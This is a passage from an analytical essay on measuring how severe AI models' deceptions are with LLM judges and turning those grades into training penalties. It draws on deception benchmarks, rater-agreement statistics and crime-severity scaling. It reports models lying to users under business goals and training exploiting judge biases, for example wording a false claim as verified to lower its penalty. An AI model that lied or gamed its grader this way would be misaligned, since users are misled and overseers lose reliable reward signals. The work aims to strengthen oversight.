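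| o4-mini | 31% | 2.44 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 34% | 2.52 | 0.86 |
| o3 | 41% | 2.22 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58% | 2.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 2.72 | 1.73 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65% | 2.69 | 1.78 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | 2.51 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79% | 2.80 | 2.22 |

The last column mostly reflects how often a model deceived. DeepSeek V3 deceived 3.7 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4, but its deceptions averaged only a third of a grade higher. Claude Sonnet 4 deceived least often, yet four other models had lower average grades when they deceived. The middle column of averages is therefore a better measure of how bad a model's lies are.

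Those averages depend on how much of the record the judge reads. For four of the models, GPT-5 also graded deception using only the step immediately after each event. When it had the wider history, the average grade for deceptive exchanges rose from 2.48 to 2.80 for DeepSeek V3 and fell from 2.06 to 1.89 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which more than doubled the gap between them. GPT-5 also flagged more exchanges when it had more context, so the averages cover somewhat different sets of deceptions.

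The grades may not measure absolute stakes. *LH-Deception* repeated the exercise with three models planning a student hackathon on a budget of under $15,000. Although some events in the consulting tasks put millions of dollars at risk, the average grade for deceptive exchanges was higher in the hackathon for GPT-4o (2.91, compared with 2.72) and o3 (2.56, compared with 2.22). It hardly changed for o4-mini. The models may have told worse lies about the hackathon, but GPT-5 may also have graded each deception relative to its task, because "materially affects decisions" doesn't define a fixed scale.

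A human expert spent three hours checking GPT-5's labels for one full run and disagreed with one of 16. The model being judged had cited a source for a measure of performance and then proposed a threshold that was not in the source. GPT-5 called this a falsification, but the expert considered it an ordinary proposal. In a larger check, three experts gave yes-or-no labels to 155 exchanges from ten runs. Their labels support the column of deception rates but not the severity grades.

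### Cohen's kappa

The agreement between GPT-5 and the experts in the larger check was 0.73 on a scale called Cohen's kappa. Two judges can agree often by luck, especially if both give the same label to nearly everything. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if both assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

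Sediqin and colleagues had human annotators label false claims as hard or soft, and their results show why correcting for chance agreement matters and why it can be confusing. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose claims split almost evenly, kappa was 0.84. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the annotators agreed on 36 of 40 claims, or 90%, but kappa was only 0.29. Nearly all of its claims were hard, which made chance agreement 0.86, so kappa was (0.90 − 0.86)/(1 − 0.86) = 0.29.

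Sediqin and colleagues argue that 0.29 understates the agreement. They also report a version of kappa that assumes the two labels are equally common, which gives 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80.

If there were two annotators, the reported numbers fit only one pattern of labels. One annotator called two claims soft, the other called four soft, and they agreed on only one of the five claims that either called soft. The 90% figure therefore does not show that people can recognize a soft claim, though five claims are too few to show that they cannot.

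The LLM judge's F1 score of 0.96 against the annotators for GPT-5.6 Sol has the same weakness. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. If "hard" counts as the positive label and 38 of the 40 claims were hard, a judge that called every claim hard would score 0.97. The 0.96 is therefore weak evidence that the judge can tell hard claims from soft ones. Its 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is much better evidence, because that agent made many soft claims.

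### Three ways to disagree

Judges can disagree about whether a statement is deceptive, which of two deceptions is worse, or how high to score deceptions in general (harshness). Suppose four judges grade the van seller's statements from 0 to 4.

| Statement | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The engine is sound" (she buys) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2. "It has had one owner" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
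| 3. "It passed its inspection" | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4. "The engine is sound" (the bank's inspection stops the sale) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Judge B scores every case one grade more severe than Judge A does. Judge C does not count a true but misleading statement as deception. Judge D scores a lie as less severe if it fails, so it ranks the caught engine lie below the inspection remark.

These differences affect the usual statistics in different ways. The next table compares each judge's grades with judge A's. Kappa here counts only identical grades as agreement, and the correlation measures how closely the grades rise and fall together.

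| Judge | Identical grades | Kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (harsher) | 0 of 4 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| C (ignores misleading truths) | 3 of 4 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| D (discounts failed lies) | 3 of 4 | 0.64 | 0.45 |

Judges A and B rank every pair of statements the same way, but their kappa suggests that they agree less often than they would by chance. Judges C and D have the same kappa for unrelated reasons. If the four judges had only said whether each statement was deceptive, A, B and D would have agreed completely.

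A weighted kappa, which counts a small disagreement as less serious than a large one, falls between these extremes. With the commonly used squared weights, it is 0.58 for judges A and B. You can't tell from a single number what kind of disagreement the judges have, so a developer needs to look at the average scores and the rankings separately.

### Whether there was a deception

Asad and colleagues, who compared models' belief in their answers with their commitment to them, used GPT-5-Nano to label answers as deceptive. They then gave three other models the same rubric and 600 of those answers. The rubric requires the judge to identify who would be misled, what false belief the answer would create, and what evidence suggests the model meant to mislead. It also lists ten innocent explanations to rule out.

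| Pair of judges | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 | 90% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5-Nano and Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5-Nano and GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5-Nano and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 0.39 |

The two judges that agreed least, GPT-5-Nano and Gemini 3.8 Flash, mostly disagreed in one direction. GPT-5-Nano had labeled about half of the 600 responses deceptive. The published agreement scores imply that Gemini labeled only about 150 deceptive, and that GPT-5-Nano had flagged nearly all of those as well. In roughly nine out of ten disagreements, GPT-5-Nano labeled the response deceptive and Gemini did not. Gemini seems to have required stronger evidence to label a response deceptive, which is much like a difference in harshness.

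GPT-5-Nano's labels matched human judgment fairly well. People agreed with it on 94% of the responses it flagged as deceptive, and it flagged 89% of the responses that people called deceptive. These figures exclude responses that people labeled "unclear", which are probably the ones judges disagree on most.

Agreement was higher in a study that gave its judges narrower questions. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), AI agents played a game in which four players each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to a player who does not share it, and a player who enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. Only one player knows which room is the death room, and that player can warn the others, stay silent or steer someone into it.

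Three LLM judges labeled the content of each message, such as which room the sender proposed for which player. They were not told who had the secret or which room was the death room. A program then combined each judge's labels with the record of the game and assigned the informed player's conduct to one of eight categories. All three judges' labels led to the same category in 346 of 392 games (88%), and two of the three matched in another 45.

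Human annotators agreed less consistently with the final classification. Three of them classified 24 games and matched it in 75%, 96% and 83% of cases, with kappas of 0.67, 0.95 and 0.78. When Casey and colleagues merged the eight categories into honest, mixed and deceptive, the third annotator's agreement rose to 88%, but the kappa fell to 0.72 because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is more likely with fewer categories.

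Narrow questions probably make LLM judges more reliable, but comparing the two studies doesn't establish this, because they used different judges and different material. Asad and colleagues also chose an even mix of flagged and unflagged responses, whereas some players in the game behaved the same way nearly every time.

Judges disagree partly about what counts as deception. Casey and colleagues count a player as deceptive if it stays silent or endorses someone else's plan that puts another player in the death room. By that definition, Grok 4.6 was deceptive in all 49 games in which it had the secret. In 69% of those games it did nothing worse, so a judge that didn't count silence or endorsement as deception could read every message correctly and put the rate at 31%.

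### Which deception is worse

None of these studies gave the same lies to several LLM judges and compared their severity scores. The closest evidence is from Abdulhai and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.58 between an LLM judge's ratings from 1 to 5 and human ratings. This suggests considerable disagreement between the judge and people, but the ratings measured how deceptive a conversation was, not how bad the deception was.

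In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026), a human rater and GPT-4.1 Mini each scored 120 responses from a Llama model for fabrication and omission, both on a scale from 0 to 100. If a score of 50 or more counts as deceptive, they agreed on 85% of the fabrication labels and 82% of the omission labels. GPT-4.1 Mini scored only one of the responses that the human found deceptive below 50 on both scales.

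The human and GPT-4.1 Mini agreed much less on the exact scores. When both considered a response deceptive, the human often gave it 100, while GPT-4.1 Mini spread its scores between 50 and 100. Luikham regards this disagreement as unimportant because most of the paper's analyses use only the yes-or-no label. But a graded penalty depends on differences in severity between deceptive responses, which a yes-or-no label doesn't record.

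The scores may differ because the human and the judge read the scale differently. The human may have used 100 to mean "certainly a fabrication", while the judge scored how much of the response was fabricated. Or the human may have thought most fabrications were equally bad. In either case, shifting one set of scores by a constant would not make the two match. If the judge gives three lies 50, 75 and 100 and the human gives all three 100, the human's scores don't show which lie is the largest.

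The human and GPT-4.1 Mini also disagreed about omissions. The human gave a low score if the response contained every fact the user needed, but GPT-4.1 Mini sometimes gave a high score because the response left out other known facts. In nine cases the human gave the higher score, mostly because the response contained a serious fabrication. GPT-4.1 Mini treated such a response as either a fabrication or an omission, while the human also scored the missing facts as an omission.

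Suppose the seller hides an engine fault by saying "The engine is sound" and does not mention that the van has a new radio. A judge who counts every missing fact would add the radio to the seller's omissions. The human rater in this study presumably would not, but would count the engine fault as both an omission and a lie. The judge and the rater could reach similar totals for different reasons.

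The study shows that a human and an LLM judge can agree well on whether a response is deceptive but poorly on how deceptive it is. It used only one of each, so it can't show whether people in general would agree with the human.

### Harshness

The best evidence on how harshly LLM judges score comes from studying essays rather than lies. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 11 language models grade 1,400 English school essays that two trained people had already scored. The essays came in four sets, each with its own scoring scale. In each set, the average scores of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two people's averages differed by only about 1%.

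That comparison is a little unfair, because the largest gap among 11 judges is usually larger than the gap between two. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, which do not automatically grow with the number of judges. The models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained people.

On a separate set of 977 Portuguese essays, the average scores of 12 models spanned 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation would have seen little difference between the harshest and the most lenient.

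Luikham found a similar pattern in ratings of how coherent the responses were. The human and GPT-4.1 Mini ranked the responses in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.84, but the less coherent responses averaged 24 from the human and 50 from GPT-4.1 Mini.

Harshness might be greater for lies than for essays, because schools have official rubrics and trained raters for essays. It might also be smaller on a scale with only five grades. For example, 15% to 33% of the scale in *LH-Deception* would be 0.6 to 1.3 grades, and the average grades for deceptive exchanges differ by only 0.9 between the highest and lowest models. GPT-5 graded all 11 models, so its general harshness does not explain their order. But it would be unsafe to compare one of these averages with a grade from another judge in another study.

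A new version of a judge can also be harsher or more lenient than the old one. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score on the Portuguese essays changed significantly in all five. It dropped by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a developer switched versions partway through training, the trained model's deceptions would seem to become more or less severe even if its behavior stayed the same.

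A constant difference in harshness is fairly easy to correct. A developer can have people score a sample, then subtract the difference between the judge's average and theirs from the judge's scores. Doing this with a sample of 100 Portuguese essays reduced the models' typical error from 191 points to 160. The remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays, including any mistakes in the human scores.

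Averaging several scores from the same judge makes the result more stable, but Sunkavalli found that it did not make the models as accurate as a second trained person on most of the English sets. Averaging does not correct a consistent bias, such as a judge always scoring 100 points too harshly.

A model's harshness can also vary with the quality of the essay. On two of the four sets of English essays, the models were harder on good essays than on weak ones, relative to the human raters. One of the other sets showed no such pattern, and the last showed the reverse. If judges of deception did something similar, they might score small lies too high and large lies too low. Subtracting the same number from every score would then leave both kinds of error.

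### What a better rubric can fix

A rubric can settle disagreements caused by a missing rule. In *Four Bridges*, most of the differences between the human annotators and the final classification involved whether the informed player had proposed the plan that put another player in the death room or only endorsed it, and whether a deceptive act still counts if the player later reveals the danger. The rubric covered both questions, so clearer wording and a few worked examples should help people apply its rules consistently.

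Similar changes would address the disputes in Luikham's study. The rubric could state that a response may contain both a fabrication and an omission, and that only facts the user needs count as omitted. It could also specify whether 100 means certainty that there was a deception or the worst possible deception.

Another straightforward improvement is to have the judge make two estimates instead of giving one grade for "magnitude or deliberateness". It could estimate the probability that the speaker meant to deceive and then, assuming he did, how much the listener stood to lose. Judges that require different amounts of evidence, as GPT-5-Nano and Gemini 3.8 Flash seem to, could then disagree about the probability without also disagreeing about the loss.

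It may be better to ask the judge these questions in separate calls. When a model scores several qualities of an essay at once, its general impression of the essay can influence all the scores. Sunkavalli measured this influence as the correlation between the scores that the statistical model could not explain. Scoring each quality in its own call cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 across six inexpensive models.

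Some questions can be settled without a judge's opinion. Sediqin and colleagues rerun a program to establish that a claim of success is false, and use an LLM judge only for the remaining questions. A developer who simulates a van sale knows the facts and can give them to the judge.

But judges can disagree even when they share a detailed rubric. The judges that Asad and colleagues compared all had the same long list of requirements, yet one pair had a kappa of only 0.39. The rubric requires evidence that "clearly" supports an attempt to mislead, and models can apply that word differently.

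Rewording a rubric can also change how harsh each judge is. Sunkavalli had the models grade some of the essays again with a paraphrased rubric. The order from harshest to most lenient stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) but changed more in English (0.56). A developer should therefore measure the judge's harshness again after changing a rubric, even if the new wording is meant to say the same thing.

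Other disagreements reflect different views about what makes a lie bad. In ten of the games in *Four Bridges*, the informed player wrote a message assigning another player to the death room, but the message was too long and the game cut off that part, so nobody saw it. The informed player had lured someone into danger if judged by what it wrote, but had only withheld information if judged by what the others received. Casey and colleagues use what the player wrote to measure deceptive behavior, and what the others received to relate that behavior to the result of the game.

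The van seller's lie about the engine, which was caught, raises the same question, and that is why judges A and D scored it differently. Adding examples to the rubric could make them agree, but only because the developer had chosen one view for them. The resulting kappa would be evidence that the judges followed the developer's rule, but not that the rule was right.

A developer who uses a panel of judges still has to choose how much weight to give the attempt and the outcome. If one judge gives a caught lie a 3 for the attempt and another gives it a 0 for the outcome, the average is 1.5, a score neither judge gave. With a majority vote, the score depends on how many judges of each kind are on the panel. Having every judge score the attempt and the outcome separately would be more informative, and the developer would then have to decide openly how much each should count.

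## Turning a severity score into a penalty

Even if a panel of judges agrees on every grade, the developer still has to convert the grades into penalties. In the *LH-Deception* rubric, a grade of 4 is worse than a grade of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The developer could relabel the five grades 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 without changing the order of the lies. But training subtracts these numbers from the model's reward, so the new labels could change which lies give the model a net gain.

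The two-lie example shows why ranking lies by severity is not enough to set penalties. The small lie gains the agent 3 and the large lie gains it 5, the judge catches 40% of each, and no penalty can exceed 6. Because the large lie gains 2 more, the agent chooses the small one only if the penalties differ by more than 2/0.4 = 5. Penalties of 0.5 and 6 work. Penalties of 1.5 and 6 rank the lies the same way but differ by only 4.5, so the agent tells the large lie.

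To set graded penalties, the developer has to know how far apart two scores are as well as which is higher. Penalties proportional to severity also require a scale with a true zero, so that a lie scored 4 is twice as bad as a lie scored 2.

### Asking people for ratios

Criminologists have tried to build such a scale for crimes. In *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang weighted offenses by seriousness. Nearly 800 police officers, students and juvenile court judges rated 141 events for the study, according to Normandeau's *The Measurement of Delinquency in Montreal* (1966). Sellin and Wolfgang preferred magnitude estimation, in which people judge how many times as serious one offense is as another. In *Towards the Measurement of Criminality in Canada* (1968), Akman, Normandeau and colleagues repeated the last stage of the study with 2,738 people.

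1. Give everyone a standard offense with a score of 10. In this case, a man steals an unlocked car and abandons it undamaged.
2. Ask for a score for every other offense in proportion to the standard, so that one twice as serious gets 20 and one half as serious gets 5. Zero and negative numbers are not allowed.
3. Combine the n scores for each offense by multiplying them together and taking the nth root, which gives the geometric mean.

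The geometric mean suits ratios. If the standard offense is scored 10, a person who scores another offense 5 judges it half as bad as the standard, and a person who scores it 20 judges it twice as bad. The geometric mean of their scores is 10, while the ordinary average is 12.5.

The groups in the original study agreed closely on the numbers as well as the order. Normandeau then compared the scores of 232 French Canadian students in Montreal with those of 105 students in Philadelphia.

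| Offense | Philadelphia | Montreal |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of $5 | 22.09 | 3.18 |
| Theft of $50 | 32.31 | 8.15 |
| Theft of $1,000 | 52.90 | 29.10 |
| Theft of $5,000 | 69.13 | 43.95 |
| Assault that puts the victim in the hospital | 115.60 | 47.70 |

Both groups put these offenses in the same order, but the Montreal scores are more spread out. Normandeau estimates that an offense scored three times as serious as another in Philadelphia would be scored about five times as serious in Montreal. By that rule, if the Philadelphia group considered one lie four times as serious as another, the Montreal group would consider it about 7.6 times as serious.

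This difference could change the agent's choice. Suppose the developer gives the large lie the maximum penalty of 6 and the small lie a proportional penalty. With a ratio of 4, the small lie's penalty is 1.5, and the agent tells the large lie. With a ratio of 7.6, the penalty falls to about 0.79. The small lie is then worth 2.68 to the agent and the large lie 2.6, so the agent tells the small one.

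Judged seriousness also rises much more slowly than the amount stolen. Stealing $5,000 instead of $5 multiplies the loss by 1,000, but it multiplies the seriousness score by only 3.1 in Philadelphia and 13.8 in Montreal. A developer who wants the expected penalty to equal the listener's loss should therefore base the penalty on that loss rather than on ratings like these.

In 1985, the U.S. Bureau of Justice Statistics published a much larger survey, *The National Survey of Crime Severity*, which asked 60,000 people to compare crimes with the theft of a bicycle. Setting off a bomb in a public building scored 24.5 if nobody was hurt, 43.9 if one person died and 72.1 if 20 people died. Respondents gave weight to both the act and the outcome, which puts them between the judges who disagreed about the engine lie that the bank's inspector caught.

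The first death added 19.4 to the bomb's score, while the next 19 added only about 1.5 each. If people judge lies in the same way, a penalty based on their ratings would rise very little as more people were deceived. A false article that cost 1,000 readers money would then get a much smaller penalty than 1,000 separate lies that did the same damage in total.

The survey also produced a few odd results. For example, a bomb that injured 20 people scored 30.5, while a bomb that injured one person scored 33.0. Each person rated only 25 of the 204 crimes, so many people who rated one of these bombings may never have seen the other. An LLM judge that scores one conversation at a time has the same problem, because it has no other lies for comparison. The developer could reduce this problem by including a few reference lies with fixed scores in every prompt.

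### Asking which is worse

People may find it easier to say which of two lies is worse than to say how many times worse it is. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone used such comparisons to build a scale. He had 266 students compare 19 offenses, from vagrancy to homicide, in all 171 possible pairs. If 90% of people say that A is worse than B, and only 55% say that B is worse than C, then A and B are further apart on the scale than B and C.

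To turn the votes into distances, Thurstone assumed that people's impressions of an offense follow a bell curve around an average. A 90% vote then corresponds to a distance of 1.28 standard deviations and a 55% vote to 0.13, so the first distance is about ten times the second. The resulting scale fitted the votes fairly well. For example, it implied that 83% of the students would consider seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did.

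One limitation of Thurstone's method for setting penalties is that its scale has no true zero. Thurstone put the zero at vagrancy because the students he surveyed considered it the least serious offense, so the scale can show how much worse one offense is than another, but not how many times worse. Adding an honest answer to the comparisons would not solve this, because nearly everyone would say that any lie was worse, and the method gives an infinite distance when the vote is unanimous.

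The second is that the method infers the distance between two lies from how much people disagree about which is worse. If everyone notices that one lie is slightly worse than another, the method places them far apart. An LLM judge that always gives the same answer to the same question would produce only unanimous votes, so a developer would need several judges, or a judge whose answers vary.

Researchers still use pairwise comparison to measure the severity of punishments. Pina-Sánchez and Gosling (2022) prefer it to scales that assume sentences are perfectly proportional to the seriousness of crimes, an assumption that can produce nonsensical scores. A court has to work out how prison compares with a fine, but a developer can compare penalties more easily because each one is a number subtracted from the same reward.

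### Fixed categories

A simpler approach is to define a few categories and give each one a number. *PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that play patients in practice interviews. Each simulated patient has a written profile, and an LLM judge looks for clinical claims that the profile contradicts or does not support. The score for factual accuracy starts at 5, and each turn with a false claim lowers it.

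| Worst false claim in the turn | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Minor | 0.80 |
| Material | 1.80 |
| Severe | 3.00 |

After the first turn with an error, each further one lowers the score by an extra 0.2. A severe error caps the score at 2, material errors in two or more turns cap it at 2.5, and the score cannot fall below 1. This schedule, from October 2026, is used to evaluate simulations, not to train a model to be honest. A simulated patient who invents a symptom has made a role-playing error, which is different from lying.

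The schedule still shows what could go wrong if a developer used one like it in training. The categories give no basis for treating a severe error as 3.75 times as bad as a minor one. If the developer doubled the deductions to use the full range up to 6, they would be 1.6 for the small lie in the two-lie example and 6 for the large one. The small lie would then be worth 2.36 and the large one 2.6, so the agent would tell the large lie.

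Counting only the worst error in each turn would encourage a liar to put all his lies in one turn. Suppose the judge rates the van seller's lie about the engine as severe and his lie about ownership as minor. His penalty would be 3.0 if he told both lies in one turn, but 3.0 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 4.0 if he told them in separate turns.

The minimum score causes a similar problem. Two turns with material errors bring the score down to 5 − 3.6 − 0.2 = 1.2. A third such turn would normally lower it by another 2.0, but the score can fall only 0.2 further before reaching the minimum. After that, more lies carry no extra penalty, just as more crimes carried none for Stigler's thief, who had already earned the maximum punishment.

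### Jumps between categories

When the penalty jumps at a boundary, a speaker has an incentive to stop just short of it. Suppose a seller can exaggerate by up to 5 units and gains 1 for each unit. The penalty is 0.5 for lies of less than 3 units and 6 for lies of 3 units or more, and the judge catches 40% of each. The seller's expected gain is 2.9 − 0.2 = 2.7 from a lie of 2.9 units and 5 − 2.4 = 2.6 from a lie of 5 units, so he exaggerates by just under 3 units. He has no incentive to exaggerate less, because the penalty is the same for a lie of 0.1 units as for one of 2.9. The federal loss table for fraud also has such jumps.

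With the penalty capped at 6, the schedule with a jump limits exaggeration more than a smooth one would. If the penalty rose steadily from 0 for the truth to 6 for a lie of 5 units, each extra unit would gain the seller 1 and add only 0.48 to his expected penalty, so he would tell the largest lie available.

The jump works only if the judge can tell which side of the boundary a lie is on. If the judge puts half of the lies of 2.9 units in the higher category, their average penalty is 3.25 and they are worth only 1.6 to the seller. He could tell a smaller lie to stay clear of the boundary, but any lie below 2.8 units is worth less than the 2.6 he gets from the largest lie, so he tells the largest one.

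Developers sometimes respond to unreliable categories by merging them. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model to write research reports, with judges who marked whether each report met a list of criteria. The judges agreed less with one another and with human experts about the middle category, "partially satisfied", so the developers reduced the three categories to two for the reward. Doing the same for lies would remove the gradation, because minor lies would receive either the same penalty as severe ones or, if merged with honest answers, no penalty.

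### Compressed scores and harsh judges

Some judges may score small lies too high and large lies too low, just as several of Sunkavalli's models scored weak essays too high and strong essays too low. Suppose the correct penalties are 0.5 for the small lie and 6 for the large one, but the judge's scores lead to penalties of 2 and 5. The small lie is now worth 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2 and the large one 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 3.0, so the agent goes back to telling the large lie, even though the judge still ranks the two correctly.

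A harsh judge who adds the same amount to both scores has a different effect.

| Judge | Penalty, small lie | Penalty, large lie | Small lie is worth | Large lie is worth | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.5 | 6 | 2.8 | 2.6 | Small lie |
| Compresses scores | 2 | 5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | Large lie |
| Adds 1, no ceiling | 1.5 | 7 | 2.4 | 2.2 | Small lie |
| Adds 8, no ceiling | 8.5 | 14 | −0.4 | −0.6 | Truth |
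| Adds 1, ceiling of 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | Large lie |

Without a ceiling, a harsh judge who adds the same amount to every score changes whether the agent gains by lying, but not which lie gains the agent more. With a ceiling, the large lie's penalty cannot rise but the small lie's can, so a harsh judge also narrows the gap between the penalties. Multiplying every score by the same factor also changes the gap. A lenient judge who scored every lie 20% lower would reduce the penalties to 0.4 and 4.8, and the agent would tell the large lie.

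*PsyInterviewee* contains an example of this narrowing. A Qwen-based judge and a DeepSeek-based judge scored the same conversations for factual accuracy, and the DeepSeek judge gave every system a lower average. With the Qwen judge, the simulator TalkDep averaged 2.69 and Patient-Ψ averaged 1.27, a gap of 1.42. With the DeepSeek judge, they averaged 1.12 and 1.01, both close to the minimum of 1, and the gap was only 0.11.

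Even random errors can compress scores if the scale has limits. Suppose a judge is equally likely to score each lie 1 point too high or 1 point too low, and penalties must stay between 0 and 6. The small lie gets a penalty of 0 or 1.5, averaging 0.75, and the large lie gets 5 or 6, averaging 5.5. The gap between them falls from 5.5 to 4.75, so the agent tells the large lie, even though the judge has no bias before the limits apply. The developer can avoid most of this by averaging several scores before applying the limits.

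A developer who knows how much a judge compresses scores can stretch them back out. The judge in the table moves each score about 45% of the way toward 3.8, so dividing each score's distance from 3.8 by 0.545 turns 2 and 5 back into 0.5 and 6. But this makes random errors 1.8 times as large. The developer also needs trustworthy scores for a sample of lies to estimate the compression.

Some training algorithms automatically cancel part of a judge's harshness. GRPO, for example, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If every answer in the group is a lie, adding a point to every penalty doesn't change these comparisons. Squeezing the penalties into a narrower range does change them, because each reward also includes what the lie gained.

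### Combining several judges

A panel's effect on the gap depends on how the developer combines the scores. Suppose two judges each give the accurate penalties, 0.5 and 6, and a third gives 2 and 5.

| Rule | Penalty, small lie | Penalty, large lie | Gap | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | 5.67 | 4.67 | Large lie |
| Median | 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | Small lie |
| Highest score | 2 | 6 | 4 | Large lie |

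Averaging the scores gives a gap equal to the mean of the judges' gaps, so one judge who compresses scores can be enough to change the agent's choice. The median isn't affected by that one judge, but if two of the three compress their scores, the median gap falls to 3, the smallest gap under any of the three rules.

Taking the highest score narrows the gap here because it uses the compressing judge's score for the small lie and the others' score for the large one. It also increases false alarms. If each of three judges independently flags one honest answer in ten, 27% of honest answers will get at least one flag, while 2.8% will get two or more. But taking the highest score catches deceptions that most of the panel misses. If two of the three judges ignore misleading truths, the median penalty for the seller's remark about the inspection is zero.

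Experiments on medical questions suggest that taking a simple average of LLM judges adds little. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen model with different judges, all using the same rubrics. On a test of medical answers, the untrained model scored 0.257, and the trained versions scored between 0.296 and 0.339 depending on the judge. Averaging the two judges whose models scored 0.296 and 0.338 produced a model that scored 0.307.

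Liu and colleagues left out the roughly 5% of answers on which those two judges disagreed most, by giving each one the average reward of its group so that it had no influence on training. This raised the result to 0.347, a small gain over the best single judge. The experiment did not involve honesty.

The same method could leave deceptive conduct unpenalized when judges disagree about it. In the earlier example, judge A gave the inspection remark a 2 out of 4 and judge C gave it a 0, a difference of half the scale and well over the 30% limit in the medical experiment. The remark would be dropped, so training would neither encourage nor discourage it, while still discouraging the outright lies. A developer could send disputed answers to a person instead of dropping them.

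Developers also have to combine verdicts on separate criteria, such as whether a statement was false and whether the listener relied on it. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that adding a fixed number of points for each criterion can give the same reward to quite different patterns of verdicts. They treat the pattern as evidence about one underlying quality and give more weight to criteria that better separate the current answers. Their method averaged 1.7 points higher than standard training across medical and science tasks and a general rubric benchmark. This weighting has a drawback for penalizing lies, because a criterion can separate answers well but be a poor measure of how badly a lie hurts the listener.

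### Errors that training exploits

A training algorithm may have thousands of chances to find a judge's errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus random noise. In this framework, reward hacking is training that increases the bias term. The dangerous biases are those that a model can trigger by changing its answer. Random noise and biases that are the same for every answer give it nothing consistent to exploit.

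The paper's list of biases includes self-certification, in which an answer contains assurances of its own quality. If a judge gives lower severity scores to claims that sound verified, a model could learn to write "My mechanic checked the engine last week" instead of "The engine is sound". This would lower the penalty while making the listener more confident in the false claim.

Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect with length. After they trained the model with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of its answers reached a 4,000-character limit, up from about 4%. The model's score on a subset of the medical test fell from 0.266 to 0.208. The judge had rewarded something other than good answers, probably including length.

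A vague rubric seems to do much less damage than one that rewards the wrong answers. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical tasks with deliberately corrupted rubrics. The model scored 43.7 on a test of medical conversations when the criteria were ambiguous, but only 4.3 when they were negated. On a multiple-choice medical exam, the two versions scored almost the same, 62.1 and 61.2, so the damage was mainly to how the model answered open questions. For a penalty on deception, a judge who sometimes confuses neighboring grades is therefore probably less dangerous than one who consistently scores a certain kind of lie above the truth.

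### Training on labeled lies

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) shows what can happen when a judge's labels for lies are used in training. In its benchmark, KnownLieBench, a language model works in customer service. The model first answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and the conversation counts only if the answer is correct. The model then receives a private business goal, such as avoiding cash refunds, but no instruction to lie. The judge, GPT-5.1, reads the conversation and flags a lie only if it can quote the false claim.

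The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with two kinds of reward:

- The outcome reward depends on what the agent finally does, such as refunding the customer's card or giving store credit. It needs no judge.
- The deception-graded reward depends on whether GPT-5.1 flagged a lie. Despite the name, it is a yes-or-no label and does not measure how large the lie was.

The researchers used each reward in two directions. The honesty direction rewarded giving customers what they were owed or avoiding lies, and the business direction rewarded the opposite. In the method with the clearest results, the model generated several conversations for each case, and they fine-tuned it on those with the best rewards. Bold marks changes whose 95% interval excludes zero.

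| Reward | Direction | Conversations with a lie | Lies that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Honesty | **51% to 40%** | 48% to 62% |
| Outcome | Business | 51% to 52% | 48% to 62% |
| Deception-graded | Honesty | 47% to 45% | **41% to 76%** |
| Deception-graded | Business | 47% to 52% | **41% to 77%** |

The same untrained model has two baselines because the researchers tested it separately for each reward. In most of the benchmark's domains, a lie succeeds if the customer does not detect it and the agent withholds what the customer is owed.

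Rewarding the right outcome reduced lying, possibly because an agent that has to issue the refund has less to lie about. Rewarding the absence of a flagged lie made no clear difference. Lies became more successful whether the deception-graded reward favored more deception or less, so the researchers attribute the increase to fine-tuning on these conversations rather than to what the reward favored.

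Multiplying the two columns does not give the total number of successful lies, because the first comes from conversations in which the agent had a business goal and the second from control conversations in which its instructions were to follow the policy accurately. The 16 models with published control results lied in about 2% or fewer of the control conversations. If the Llama model also lied rarely in them, its success rates are based on few lies. The intervals are wide, and the true increase after honesty training could be anywhere from 11 to 62 percentage points.

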